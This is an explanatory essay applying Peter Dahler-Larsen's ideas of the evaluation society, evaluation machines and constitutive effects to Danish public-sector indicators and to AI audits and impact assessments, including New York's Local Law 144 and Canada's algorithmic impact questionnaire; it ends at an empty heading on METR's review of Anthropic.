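# Dahler-Larsen's "evaluation society" and "evaluation machines", applied to AI audits and assessments

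## What are the evaluation society and evaluation machines?

An evaluation society is one in which people expect evaluation, auditing, accreditation and benchmarking almost everywhere, and in which these checks shape social life. In *The Evaluation Society* (2012), the Danish political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen tries to explain where this expectation comes from. Dahler-Larsen teaches evaluation and is a former president of the European Evaluation Society, so the criticism comes from within the profession. The book counts school inspection, hospital accreditation and performance indicators as evaluation, because Dahler-Larsen thinks their functions are no longer clearly different. Audits and benchmarks of AI systems would also fit, though that extension is not Dahler-Larsen's. The book calls the most rigid form of evaluation an evaluation machine, meaning a mandatory, repeated and standardised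 system that depends little on any person's judgement.

### Why organisations evaluate

The book's central question is why managers and institutions support the idea of evaluation much more strongly than the evidence about actual evaluations warrants. That evidence concerns instrumental use, which means that somebody reads the findings and acts differently because of them.

Student questionnaires about teaching are a good example. Dahler-Larsen's later essay *Evaluering eller demokrati?* ("Evaluation or democracy?") discusses them in some detail, citing research that finds the scores have little or no correlation with how much students learn and are biased against women and minorities. Universities still send the questionnaires out, though response rates are often low. When challenged, they point to accreditation, but accreditors ask only that universities involve students in a systematic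 and considered way, not that they use a form for every course.

Dahler-Larsen tests three models of organisation against this puzzle. In the rational model, an organisation has goals, and its managers use evaluation to check whether they are reaching them. Evaluation is meant to provide control and predictability. Most evaluators prefer the learning model, in which staff learn from the findings and improve. Dahler-Larsen finds this model too optimistic. Learning takes time and effort, and the model cannot adequately explain evaluations that nobody connects to any decision, or organisations that say one thing in the report and do another.

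The institutional model explains why organisations evaluate even when they don't use the results. Organisations need legitimacy, and they get it by doing what their surroundings regard as proper. They therefore adopt topics, criteria, designs and follow-up routines from outside, whether or not these fit together or have any effect. Evaluation becomes partly a ritual. A university that collects and files its questionnaires but changes nothing still secures its standing with the ministry and the accreditor.

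The uneven spread of evaluation in Denmark fits this account better than the rational one. According to Dahler-Larsen, Danish authorities evaluate teaching, research, health care and social work intensively, while the armed forces, the church and the royal house feel no comparable pressure. Evaluation of the country's part in wars has been patchy or absent, although wars would be among the first things evaluated if the stakes decided. The evidence is more mixed for workplace assessments, which European Union rules require every Danish workplace to carry out at least every three years. These assessments lead to some improvements, especially where managers support them and employees have a say. But the amount of follow-up has no correlation with how serious people think the problems at their workplace are, so a mandatory ritual can be put to real use without directing that use to where the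 need is greatest.

### From many voices to a single score

Dahler-Larsen argues that the beliefs behind evaluation rituals have changed over three historical phases: modernity, reflexive modernity and the audit society. Each phase has its own myth, in the anthropological sense of a widely shared belief that holds a social order together and seems reasonable to the people inside it.

The myth of modernity was progress through reason. Evaluation was left to experts, who asked whether a policy had reached its goals and tended to neglect the political question of whether those were the right goals.

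Reflexive modernity, a term associated with the sociologist Ulrich Beck, began when the side effects of progress, such as pollution, climate change and stress, became a main concern. Dahler-Larsen's essay in *Kvalitative perspektiver på evalueringer i sundhedsvæsenet* (2011), a Danish journal issue on evaluation in health care, gives the fullest account of what followed. People stopped believing that everyone would converge on one rational view. They replaced the idea of progress with "development", which has no known direction and no point at which anything is good enough. Evaluators responded with participatory, user-oriented and learning-oriented methods, which all gathered many parties' views and looked for side effects that a specialised organisation would miss.

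This went wrong in several ways. An evaluator can say clearly whether a numerical target has been met, but not whether every stakeholder's wishes have been met, because those wishes conflict. The result therefore depended heavily on who weighed them, and two evaluators could judge the same situation quite differently without either seeing a problem. Evaluators promised underprivileged groups influence to get them to take part, and later found it hard to go back and explain how little had come of it. Practitioners lost their enthusiasm as the evaluations kept coming. Politicians and senior managers had to answer for whole sectors, but could not get an overview from the many subjective, incompatible reports they received. Dahler-Larsen (2014) adds in *Evaluation and NPM* that critics also thought these evaluations unreliable and too little used.

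The demand for stricter forms of evaluation came partly from the failings of the looser ones. The audit society gave managers what they had been missing. Its myth is assurance, the idea that someone should check activities before they go wrong. Its systems were meant to end the kind of discussions that evaluators in reflexive modernity had wanted to start. Dahler-Larsen links its rise to the preoccupation with rare disasters after 2001 and to media scandals that made officials want proof that everything was under control.

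This history is a sketch, and the 2011 essay presents it as one. Reflexive modernity and the audit society are simplified types that real evaluations mix, and the conflict between them continues from one organisation to the next. *The Power and Paradoxes of Evaluation Systems* (Andersen, 2021) describes a simpler motive that may have mattered as much. Evaluators had worried since their field began that nobody used their reports, and building evaluation into an organisation's permanent routines looked like a solution.

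### What comes from Michael Power

The term "audit society" comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes an explosion of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s. Medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits joined financial ones, and Power traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control. The subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, suggests that checking may comfort people more than it informs them.

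Dahler-Larsen adopts the name "audit society" and the link between checking and anxiety about risk. The later book adds an account of how evaluators' own earlier methods helped bring that society about, a detailed model of its main instrument, and a long argument about how that instrument affects democracy.

Dahler-Larsen borrows from Power's thesis and inherits some of its weaknesses. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) identifies three that critics had found: the thesis relied too heavily on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (to look only at cases where the effect was already visible), and it had no theory of the mechanism by which audit keeps itself going. Dahler-Larsen's Danish material helps with the focus on Britain, and his institutional model goes some way towards explaining the mechanism. The sampling problem remains, because most of his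 examples come from schools, hospitals and universities, which are among the most heavily checked institutions.

### The parts of an evaluation machine

The evaluation machine is the audit society's preferred form of evaluation. The machine's features, as the book's epilogue and the 2011 essay describe them, support one another.

An evaluation machine is mandatory for the organisations it inspects, and is backed by laws, approval procedures and sanctions. It repeats its evaluations at known intervals and with known criteria, which allows each layer of management to report upwards that things are under control. It also aims for full coverage, at least of everything that matters by the system's own criteria, and can summarise the quality of an entire hospital in a single smiley face.

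An evaluation machine is depersonalised. Handbooks, guidelines and fixed indicators replace the evaluator's discretion, so that the result should be the same whoever does the work. In reflexive modernity an evaluation report had an author, whereas a machine's report has only an institution's name on the cover. Dahler-Larsen (2015), in an essay also called *The Evaluation Society*, describes structures that work "without any subjective or human representation".

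An evaluation machine is abstract, in that inspectors look at the arrangements for controlling the work and seldom at the work itself. The 2011 essay gives the example of a secretary who cannot make out a word in a doctor's dictated patient notes and types a row of dots in its place. If harm follows, the question for the system is whether management had issued an instruction on inaudible dictation and made sure that staff knew of it. Accreditors can check that such an instruction exists, but it is much harder to check whether anybody pays attention when it matters. Dahler-Larsen reads research on accidents as suggesting that attention prevents more of them than rules do.

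Abstraction lets people inspect a practice they know little about. According to Dahler-Larsen, practitioners may know the work best, the designers of the evaluation machine less well, and its operators least. A machine for evaluating schools may contain a good deal about quality management but very little about teaching.

Finally, inspectors have less work because the school or hospital they inspect must now produce data about itself, and the total amount of data may well grow.

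In *The Swedish Evaluation Machinery in Higher Education*, Segerholm, Hult and colleagues (2019) applied the metaphor to Sweden's national system of quality assurance for universities, using six case studies and about a hundred interviews. They found machinery, including standardised procedures and economic incentives, but it needed a large human workforce, including specialists they call "qualocrats". The detailed guidelines meant to produce uniform judgements also required a great deal of interpretation. "Depersonalised" is therefore best read as an aim, because people still make the judgements, even though this isn't visible in the published result.

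Dahler-Larsen broadly treats the evaluation machine as an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened model against which to compare real cases, and it belongs to one phase only. Much evaluation looks nothing like it. *Reflections on vocabularies in research on evaluation* (Dahler-Larsen, 2016) goes further and describes the machine as "just a metaphor", an early term that needs theoretical specification. Dahler-Larsen was responding to a set of studies of Swedish schools, where researchers had counted about thirty evaluation systems operating at once, and thought "web of evaluation" might turn out to be a better image for them. Whether a particular procedure is an evaluation machine is therefore a matter of degree, to be judged feature by feature.

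### The charges

The first criticism is that nobody knows what evaluation systems cost. Besides consultants and computer systems, they require working time from everyone who supplies documentation, and they are notoriously bad at recording how much. The 2011 essay gives the hypothetical example of a quality system meant to raise standards in two poor hospital departments. To find the two, twenty-two good departments must report as well, and hardly anyone weighs the burden on the twenty-two against the gain at the two. Dahler-Larsen also notes, with the public management scholar Christopher Pollitt, that the systems themselves are rarely evaluated. The missing figures are a good reason to count the costs, but they do not show that the costs exceed the benefits.

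Rigidity is easier to document. In one hospital ward, software would not let staff continue until they had ticked a box confirming that the patient had a contact person. Emergency treatment sometimes had to come first, so staff afterwards registered a contact person who might be fictitious, leaving a record that was complete but could be wrong. Andersen found a related difficulty in the Danish employment services, where the permanence and fixed methods that gave an evaluation system its influence also made its findings less useful and radical change less likely.

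Dahler-Larsen also thinks that evaluation machines degrade professional work, and compares them with the surveillance of labour in early factories. Teachers and nurses had standards, habits of self-criticism and pride in their craft before formal evaluation arrived, and forgetting this makes the benefits of evaluation look larger. The book supports the claim of degradation mostly with the factory analogy. The later essay gives somewhat more evidence, citing a research review that points to frustration and lost motivation among some public employees, but it also reports that reactions vary widely.

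The most original criticisms concern the kind of quality that gets measured. Dahler-Larsen distinguishes microquality, the quality of small parts measured separately, from macroquality, the effect on society as a whole. Suppose a system compares each maternity clinic's rate of caesarean sections with the national average. Staff at a clinic far from the average will ask why, but those at a clinic close to it have no reason to think further. If the rate rises everywhere, every clinic can stay near the average while the national rate reaches a level that nobody has debated. Dahler-Larsen concedes that someone could use the data to raise the issue, but the system doesn't give anyone that job. It can even reward a department for passing difficult cases to others.

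Evaluation machines also encourage defensive quality, the avoidance of measurable faults, over offensive quality, which means trying untested solutions and accepting some low scores. Dahler-Larsen accepts that nobody wants an experimental attitude in heart surgery, aviation or nuclear power, and that the audit society's methods are easier to defend where safety is the main concern. He objects to the balance between the two kinds of quality, because many pressing problems, such as patients who fall between medical specialities, need solutions that are not yet on any checklist. He also worries that evaluation has constitutive effects, meaning that it helps shape the practice it supposedly only describes.

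### Modest promises and weak thinking

Dahler-Larsen still values evaluation, because a democratic society needs systematic knowledge of what its own measures do. The 2015 essay suggests that wars need more evaluation. The book recommends restraint. Evaluators should promise less, because neither endless learning nor total control is possible. They should weigh the drawbacks of their systems against what the systems achieve, and they should have to face the people who live with the results.

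Dahler-Larsen's democratic argument draws on the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, who sees democracy as permanently unfinished and its basic terms as always open to dispute. Dahler-Larsen holds that "quality" and "effectiveness" are such terms. An evaluation machine that fixes their meaning in advance settles part of a debate before citizens have had it, so evaluation should sometimes depart from the official list of what to measure.

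This requires an attitude called "weak thinking", a term from the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo. People who think this way do without absolute foundations and do not insist that their views are true. Dahler-Larsen adds that some knowledge is still more systematic and verifiable than other knowledge. An evaluator who thinks weakly knows that the chosen criteria are one perspective among several, expects the evaluation to have unplanned effects, and questions the democratic legitimacy of an evaluation machine while it is still being built.

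Advice to be modest is hard to apply to evaluation machines, because it is addressed to a person and the machines are designed so that the individual does not matter. In a later essay, Dahler-Larsen acknowledges part of this difficulty, which is that in some large systems it is unclear who is responsible and who could change anything. He proposes experiments that would bring the parties together to deliberate about the systems they share. But he had already expressed doubts about how far deliberation can go, asking in the 2016 article how long such a discussion should last and whether all evaluation is supposed to stop in the meantime.

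## How can an evaluation change what it measures?

An evaluation can change what it measures by setting the terms in which people think about a practice and then giving them reasons to act on those terms. Dahler-Larsen calls the results constitutive effects, because the evaluation helps constitute, or form, what it measures. In the 2015 essay, Dahler-Larsen builds on Alain Desrosières, a French historian of statistics. People have to sort the world into categories before they can count anything, and when people later act on the numbers, the world comes to fit those categories a little better.

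### Five places to look

The essay looks for constitutive effects in five domains, starting with the content of the work. When test results matter, teachers choose topics and materials to suit the test. In *Ingen kan sige sig fri* ("No one can claim exemption"), a 2022 history of the concept, Dahler-Larsen points out that Denmark's national tests cover reading but not writing, because writing is too hard to score automatically. He asks how this affects the way teachers and pupils approach the subject.

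Evaluation also affects timing. *Konsekvenser af indikatorer* ("Consequences of indicators") (Dahler-Larsen, 2008) describes a Danish hospital department that had to write to a patient's own doctor within three days of an examination. Some blood tests took longer than that to analyse, so the department sent an empty letter to meet the deadline and a real one when the results arrived.

Evaluation also changes people's roles and identities. A satisfaction survey encourages students to judge a course as customers judge a service. Teachers adapt to the survey, and differences in their popularity affect their relationships with one another and with the head of the school.

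These changes can combine into a worldview. PISA, the OECD's international comparison of school pupils, presents education as a competition between countries. That makes sense only if all countries want the same things from their schools.

The fifth domain is how people know things. An evaluation can alter other sources of knowledge that people rely on, including those the evaluation itself uses. Dahler-Larsen's example is the Danish system for counting research publications.

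Some of these effects are much easier to observe than others. Anyone with access to the files could count the empty letters, but the claim about PISA is an interpretation.

### The Danish points system

Denmark introduced its bibliometric research indicator (BFI) in 2009. According to the Danish research agency's planning note, *Samlet notat om den bibliometriske forskningsindikator* (Forsknings- og Innovationsstyrelsen, 2008), the purpose was to strengthen the quality of research and encourage publication in the most respected outlets. About 500 researchers in 68 expert groups listed the journals and publishers that would count and sorted them into two levels. The upper level was limited to outlets that together published about 20 per cent of the field's work worldwide. Dahler-Larsen explains that the extra points for publishing in the upper level were meant to stop researchers from simply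 publishing more and poorer work, as a study had found researchers doing in Australia.

Aarhus University's *The Bibliometric Research Indicator (BFI)*, a guide for staff, gives the main point values:

| Publication | Ordinary level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in a publisher's book | 0.5 | 2 |
| Whole book from a publisher | 5 | 8 |

From 2018 the expert groups could also name a few journals to a third level, worth 5 points an article.

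Once the system was fully in place, the state used the points to divide a quarter of its new basic research funding among the universities. *Quantitative quality* (Deutz, Drachen and colleagues, 2021) puts the value of one point at about €200 in 2010 and about €2,000 in 2014. At the 2014 value, a university would receive roughly €2,000 for an ordinary article, €6,000 for an upper-level article and €1,000 for a chapter from an ordinary publisher, though the real sums varied between fields and co-authors' universities shared the points. The pool was fixed, so if every university had doubled its points, none would have gained any money.

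The ministry recommended that universities not use the formula to divide money internally. Deutz and colleagues report that it was still not uncommon for department heads to tell researchers to earn at least two points a year, or to pay them for publishing in certain journals.

Dahler-Larsen argues that in this case the publication count depends on peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work. Only peer-reviewed publications earn points, and committees of researchers decide which outlets belong in the upper group. This is a good objection to the common argument that counting is better than peer review because it is more objective. It is a weaker objection to the agency, which had made peer review one of its stated principles and accepted that only researchers know which outlets matter.

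The indicator may also have changed peer review. Dahler-Larsen describes editors who invite him to write a chapter, promise him points because the book is peer-reviewed, and say they are sure the review will not lead to rejection. Such a review can still improve a text, but editors no longer use it to decide whether to publish the text, so "peer-reviewed" means less even though points now depend on it.

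Dahler-Larsen also asked one of the system's architects what would stop him from collecting points with many minor publications. The architect answered that Dahler-Larsen was welcome to try, but would care too much about his colleagues' opinion. The indicator therefore relied on academic norms that it did not reward and might weaken. These anecdotes show how the damage could happen, but not how common it was.

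### Whose intentions?

Dahler-Larsen rejects the phrase critics usually use for such results, "unintended consequences", most fully in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators* (2014). To call an effect unintended, one has to know what was intended, and he doesn't think official statements of purpose are reliable evidence of that. Many people help shape an evaluation system, they want different things, and they change their minds over time. Using the phrase also means taking the point of view of the system's designer, when the analyst could take that of many other people in society.

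The 2008 report gives the example of a government that publishes schools' average grades without adjusting for pupils' social background. Statisticians will say the figures are no guide to the quality of the teaching, but well-off parents who want to know where the able children go will find them more useful than adjusted figures. It is very hard to establish whether the resulting social sorting was intended.

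The BFI raises the same difficulty, because whether its effect on Danish-language publications was unintended depends on which statement of its aims one reads. *Publication Profiles*, a chapter on the BFI's effects, finds these publications clearly in retreat, "in contrast to what was intended". Yet in its planning note, the agency asked for more internationalisation and required upper-level outlets to use an international language, with possible exceptions for a few subjects such as law and history.

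Sometimes intentions are fairly clear, as with the ministry's advice against using the formula inside universities. When a ministry representative heard that some universities were applying the counts to individuals, the representative replied that this had never been the intention. Dahler-Larsen's objection here is more about responsibility. He regards the reply as an outdated excuse, since people who build such systems can find out what effects the systems have and respond.

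Constitutive effects are not always bad. Dahler-Larsen cites research on hospital staff who bend the registration rules to allow further examinations when a patient's condition is uncertain.

### The difference from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. Dahler-Larsen's simple form of indicator fixation is similar: people pursue a measure even though it reflects quality poorly. For example, English emergency departments under pressure to shorten the time patients waited to see staff hired "hello nurses" to greet new arrivals. The recorded wait could fall without anyone getting treatment sooner.

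In the advanced form, the indicator becomes the definition of quality. If a local authority defines a good school as one with high scores on certain tests, it is then hard to argue that the tests measure school quality poorly.

Goodhart's law requires a fixed object, so that an observer can see the measure diverge from it. In advanced fixation, people's idea of the object shifts towards the measure. Scores then agree closely with "quality", so a statistician comparing them would find nothing wrong. Both effects can occur together when some people keep the old idea of quality and others adopt the new one.

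### How the effects spread

Dahler-Larsen later argued that human judgement, often recommended as a check on crude metrics, can strengthen their influence, drawing on fifteen short incidents from Danish research life. In one, a senior researcher told younger colleagues which methodological requirements they must meet to get into "the good journals". In another, members of a research committee wanted to take the BFI lists seriously because future hiring panels might have to use the scores, even if they themselves gave the scores little weight. Yet the sums at stake for a department were tiny. One researcher calculated that he would need to produce an extra book every year for 120 years to match the income from his latest external grant.

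People were responding to what they thought the indicator might become, and telling others to do the same. Dahler-Larsen admits that his choice of incidents is subjective and that some are only rumours. A few are counterexamples, such as the research groups that ignored the indicator because they trusted journals' existing reputations more.

The second extension concerns how results circulate, which Dahler-Larsen argues in *The Circulation of Evaluative Information* depends on infrastructure, interests and rules. He compares two cases. One is Google Scholar, whose citation counts circulate everywhere, although nobody outside Google knows exactly how it produces them. As more researchers set up public profiles to promote themselves and see who is citing them, colleagues without one may seem to have something to hide.

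The mandatory Danish workplace assessments hardly circulate. In a survey covering 2,221 public workplaces, 13.2 per cent of employees' work environment representatives said the latest assessment had produced no action plan, although the law requires one, and another 8.6 per cent did not know whether it had. Dahler-Larsen proposed publishing the assessments to put pressure on employers. Managers objected that the assessments were a tool for internal use.

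These cases differ in too many ways to show which of the three factors matters most. A smaller comparison in the same article is more informative. One consulting company surveys both students and staff at the University of Copenhagen about their surroundings, and presents the answers in almost the same format, down to the colours. Anyone can read the students' results, but the staff results are on an internal site. Technical obstacles can hardly explain this difference, which leaves the other two factors, rules and interests.

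### Three critiques of evaluation

In the 2015 essay, Dahler-Larsen examines three common critiques of evaluation and finds that each rests on an idealised figure or state of affairs.

Dahler-Larsen rejects the critique that evaluation is the enemy of authentic life because it forces artificial categories onto natural things, such as the relation between teacher and pupil. He replies that teaching was never natural, since people in every period have shaped it through their ideas about children, authority and the good society. A critic who wants to go back to life before measurement also has to say how far back, and whether to give up thermometers and mirrors too. Dahler-Larsen does accept a weaker version of the critique, that nobody can question everything at once and that some things, such as love for one's children, lose their meaning when rated from one to ten. We may decide to protect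 these things from evaluation because we care about them, without claiming that they are more authentic.

Critics who focus on side effects argue that imperfect measures produce perverse results, and they usually recommend better indicators. Dahler-Larsen responds with his argument about intentions, because these critics imagine a rational architect whose good plans went wrong. He adds that measurement can help put a problem on the public agenda, as it has with the psychosocial work environment. A survey can contribute legitimately to democratic debate even though its makers had to choose its categories.

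According to the third critique, evaluation is a form of power. This critique often draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how people under observation learn to discipline themselves. Dahler-Larsen thinks the critique is probably right about the link between evaluation and institutions, but that it overstates how central the observer is and how passive the victim is. For example, police and demonstrators film each other. The Danish upper secondary teachers he followed argued about whether student satisfaction surveys were accurate, fair and useful.

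I find this last reply the least convincing of the three.

Teachers' arguments about a survey may not change anything. In the 2022 article, Dahler-Larsen reports that teachers who doubted the surveys still used good scores to attract pupils, when two colleagues would have lost their jobs to falling enrolment. This fits the critique from power rather well.

### The contestability differential

Dahler-Larsen holds that all evaluation depends on the evaluation being harder to challenge than its object. An evaluation has to make its object questionable by suggesting that a school or hospital, for example, might need to change. The evaluation itself must stand firm, supported by trust in its methods, the reputation of the institution behind it, or legal force. He calls this gap the contestability differential and compares evaluating to turning a tight screw with a screwdriver, where a person without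 firm footing turns themselves instead of the screw.

The gap may not open if the object is too solid, which is how Dahler-Larsen explains why nobody evaluates flags or royal families. It may also not open if critics have discredited the evaluation. He claims that if an evaluation becomes more contested than its object, "then it cannot operate".

Evaluators can defend the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure by casting doubt on their critics. At a conference, a lecturer harshly criticised the use of publication counts to measure research quality. The presenter replied that scores correlate strongly with reputation, so good researchers had nothing to fear, implying that the lecturer objected because he was not a good researcher.

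Dahler-Larsen's claim that a heavily contested evaluation cannot operate is hard to reconcile with his finding that indicators often have real consequences even when everyone involved knows they give a poor picture. He allows that power can sustain an evaluation people don't believe in, but this makes the claim nearly circular, because any evaluation that survives must then have had enough support. To test the claim, a researcher would have to measure how contested an evaluation is separately from whether it survives.

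Researchers disputed the BFI from the start, but it ran for about twelve years before a political agreement ended it in December 2021. The official reason was that it was too expensive to administer. Jesper Schneider, who had advised the ministry on the choice of indicator, told Dalland (2023), in *Fastfrosset indikator* ("Frozen indicator"), that the real reason was more likely its unpopularity with people who managed to persuade politicians. If he is right, opponents did end the indicator, but only after they persuaded the people with the power to abolish it.

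### What would count against the theory?

Dahler-Larsen concedes that the domains exclude almost nothing, and that a researcher who looks for a constitutive effect can probably find one. He therefore calls the idea a "sensitizing concept", meaning that it guides where researchers look without specifying exactly what they must find. The idea is thus close to unfalsifiable as a general claim about evaluation.

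Researchers can test claims about a particular indicator's effects because they can state in advance which change to expect and where. The 2008 report distinguishes changes in how people talk, in decisions and in institutions, and acknowledges that some evaluations add only a little new vocabulary. It also suggests that effects will vary with factors such as whether results are public, what sanctions follow and how strongly a profession holds to its own values.

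Deutz and colleagues provide a partial test in their study of Danish publications from 2009 to 2019. They found a shift towards higher-ranked outlets in the natural sciences and technology, the social sciences and the humanities, but no apparent change in the health sciences. Earlier research had found relatively modest effects in science and medicine, and attributed them to those fields' long history of competing on other measures, such as journals' citation rates. That would explain the lack of change in the health sciences, but not the shift in the natural sciences. Humanities researchers also published more in anthologies, although a chapter generally earns fewer points than an article, so the points cannot fully explain the changes.

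A change after 2009 also does not prove that the indicator (BFI) caused it. *The scientific impact of Danish research 1980-2020* finds that the relative citation impact of Danish research has fallen continuously since 2010, the year the payments began. Several comparable countries saw similar declines, though Denmark's began earlier and looks steeper. The indicator, or something else particular to Denmark, could explain only that difference.

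Comparing universities within Denmark would be a better test, because some managers reinforced the national indicator with internal rules and others weakened it. If similar departments changed their publishing by the same amount under both kinds of manager, that would be evidence against an effect of those internal incentives. The indicator could still have had a wider effect, since researchers whose own university ignored the points may have acted on rumours about their future importance. Dahler-Larsen's work on gatekeepers makes the theory more realistic here, but harder to refute.

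The end of the BFI offers another way to test whether the indicator changed researchers' idea of good research. Universities continued to receive money based on the 2020 count, so new publications no longer earned them anything. Researchers should gradually return to their older habits if they had only been following the money, but go on favouring the same outlets if their idea of good research had changed. The test is imperfect because some universities wanted a replacement. Bennike and Melchiorsen (2022) report in *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University* that Aalborg set up a committee in August 2022 to design its own indicator, for use in its budgets from 2024.

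## Are AI audits and impact assessments evaluation machines?

Dahler-Larsen developed the idea of the evaluation machine using schools, hospitals and universities as cases, and no published work appears to apply *The Evaluation Society* at length to AI audits. Evaluation scholars do write about AI, but largely as a tool for their own work. This use is a main concern of *Artificial Intelligence and Evaluation*, edited by Nielsen, Mazzeo Rinaldi and Petersson. The researchers who study AI audits come mostly from law, computer science and the sociology of science, and when they use a theory of auditing, it tends to be Michael Power's. Calling an AI audit an evaluation machine therefore extends Dahler-Larsen's idea to a new area, and how well it fits depends on the audit.

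### Similar arguments from other fields

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented estimate of how an automated system may affect people, which the system's owner usually has to complete before using the system. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors partly construct the "impacts" they report. An impact is a measurable stand-in for a harm, and someone can be held accountable for it. For a new road, for example, an assessor can measure the noise at the nearest houses, and the authorities can hold the builder to a limit. Lost sleep is harder to measure, and if the assessment form has no place for it, the builder doesn't have to address it.

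*Assembling Accountability*, which the same researchers wrote for Data & Society, lists ten things that any system of impact assessment has to settle, including who carries out the assessment, when it happens, whether the public can see it and what counts as an impact. Settling these things is close to what Dahler-Larsen calls constitutive effects, but it happens earlier. Teachers adapt to a test over several years, whereas an impact assessment can fix what counts as harm before the AI system has affected anyone.

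In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst asks how companies would respond if the law required them to write impact assessments. Regulators would have to trust companies to some extent, because only a system's builders know enough about it. Selbst expects fear of lawsuits and the pursuit of profit to shape the assessments, which at first would do little to make companies consider social effects early. This is much what we would expect from Dahler-Larsen's institutional model. But Selbst is more hopeful about what this ritual produces, because even half-hearted assessments create records that lawmakers can learn from.

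In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine who will carry out the audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and traditional audit firms are well placed to win the work. They warn that the methods academics developed over about a decade to test algorithms may not survive these firms' standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines. AI audits could then become more machine-like because of who sells them, which would add a commercial cause to the institutional ones Dahler-Larsen describes.

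### New York's bias audits

As written, New York City's Local Law 144 looks like an evaluation machine. It covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists the employer's two main duties as having a "bias audit" of the tool done within the past year and telling candidates about the tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

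The audit's central number is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 450 applicants from three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.80 |
| C | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

Auditors do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

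The ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead. If the tool selected only 45 people from group A the following year and treated the other groups as before, group A's rate would fall to 22.5 per cent and group B's 24 per cent would be the highest. Group C's ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, even though the tool selected no more people from group C. A tool that chose people by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group but would be useless for finding good employees.

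Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet, although American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish the 0.60 above and keep using the tool. Local Law 144 allows the city to fine employers for not having an audit, but not for poor results.

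In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because under the city's rules it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. The title refers to this uncertainty.

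Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may really have produced such even results, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. A wider search for every audit published up to early November 2024 still found only 116.

The city's enforcement was no better, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies. The staff also tested the complaints line, and 75 per cent of their calls were misdirected, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,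 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The department now has a new commissioner, more money and a research division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

Dahler-Larsen objects that evaluation machines cover too much. New York's audits follow a fixed formula and repeat every year, but so far they cover very little. His theory fits the law's vocabulary better. The law calls its calculation a "bias audit", a term *Null Compliance* avoids because the audits measure only one kind of bias, against a narrow set of groups that leaves out age and disability, for example. If employers and applicants come to think that a tool with good ratios is unbiased, that would be a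 constitutive effect in Dahler-Larsen's sense, though nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has something closer to a full evaluation machine. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The department must publish the result and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

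The assessment is an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions. The department answers questions about risk, such as whether the people affected are especially vulnerable and how easily someone could reverse a decision's effects, and these answers add points to a raw impact score. Other questions concern mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted experts and has documented procedures for testing its data for bias. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score.

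The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. From level II upwards, the department must obtain a peer review. At levels I and II the software may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

A system with a raw score of 55 per cent is at level III. If the department has enough mitigation measures, the deduction brings the score below 50 and the system drops to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Each step is defensible, because a carefully managed system probably is less dangerous. But documented procedures can help a department do without a human decision-maker, and a department just above a boundary has an incentive to revisit its answers. This example doesn't show that any department has acted on that incentive.

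The mitigation questions are also abstract in Dahler-Larsen's sense. A department earns points for having a documented procedure whether or not anyone finds the bias, much as the hospital in the earlier example could satisfy accreditors with an instruction on inaudible dictation. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a project that tries out alternatives, makes a similar criticism of impact assessments in general. It argues that self-reported checklists can demonstrate compliance without tracing the experiences of the people a system would affect.

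Canada's questionnaire first sorts systems by risk and then puts the heaviest duties on the most dangerous, so a harmless system doesn't carry the whole burden of a harmful one. The hospital accreditors Dahler-Larsen describes didn't sort by risk first, and doing so partly addresses his complaint about the burden on good departments.

### METR's review of Anthropic

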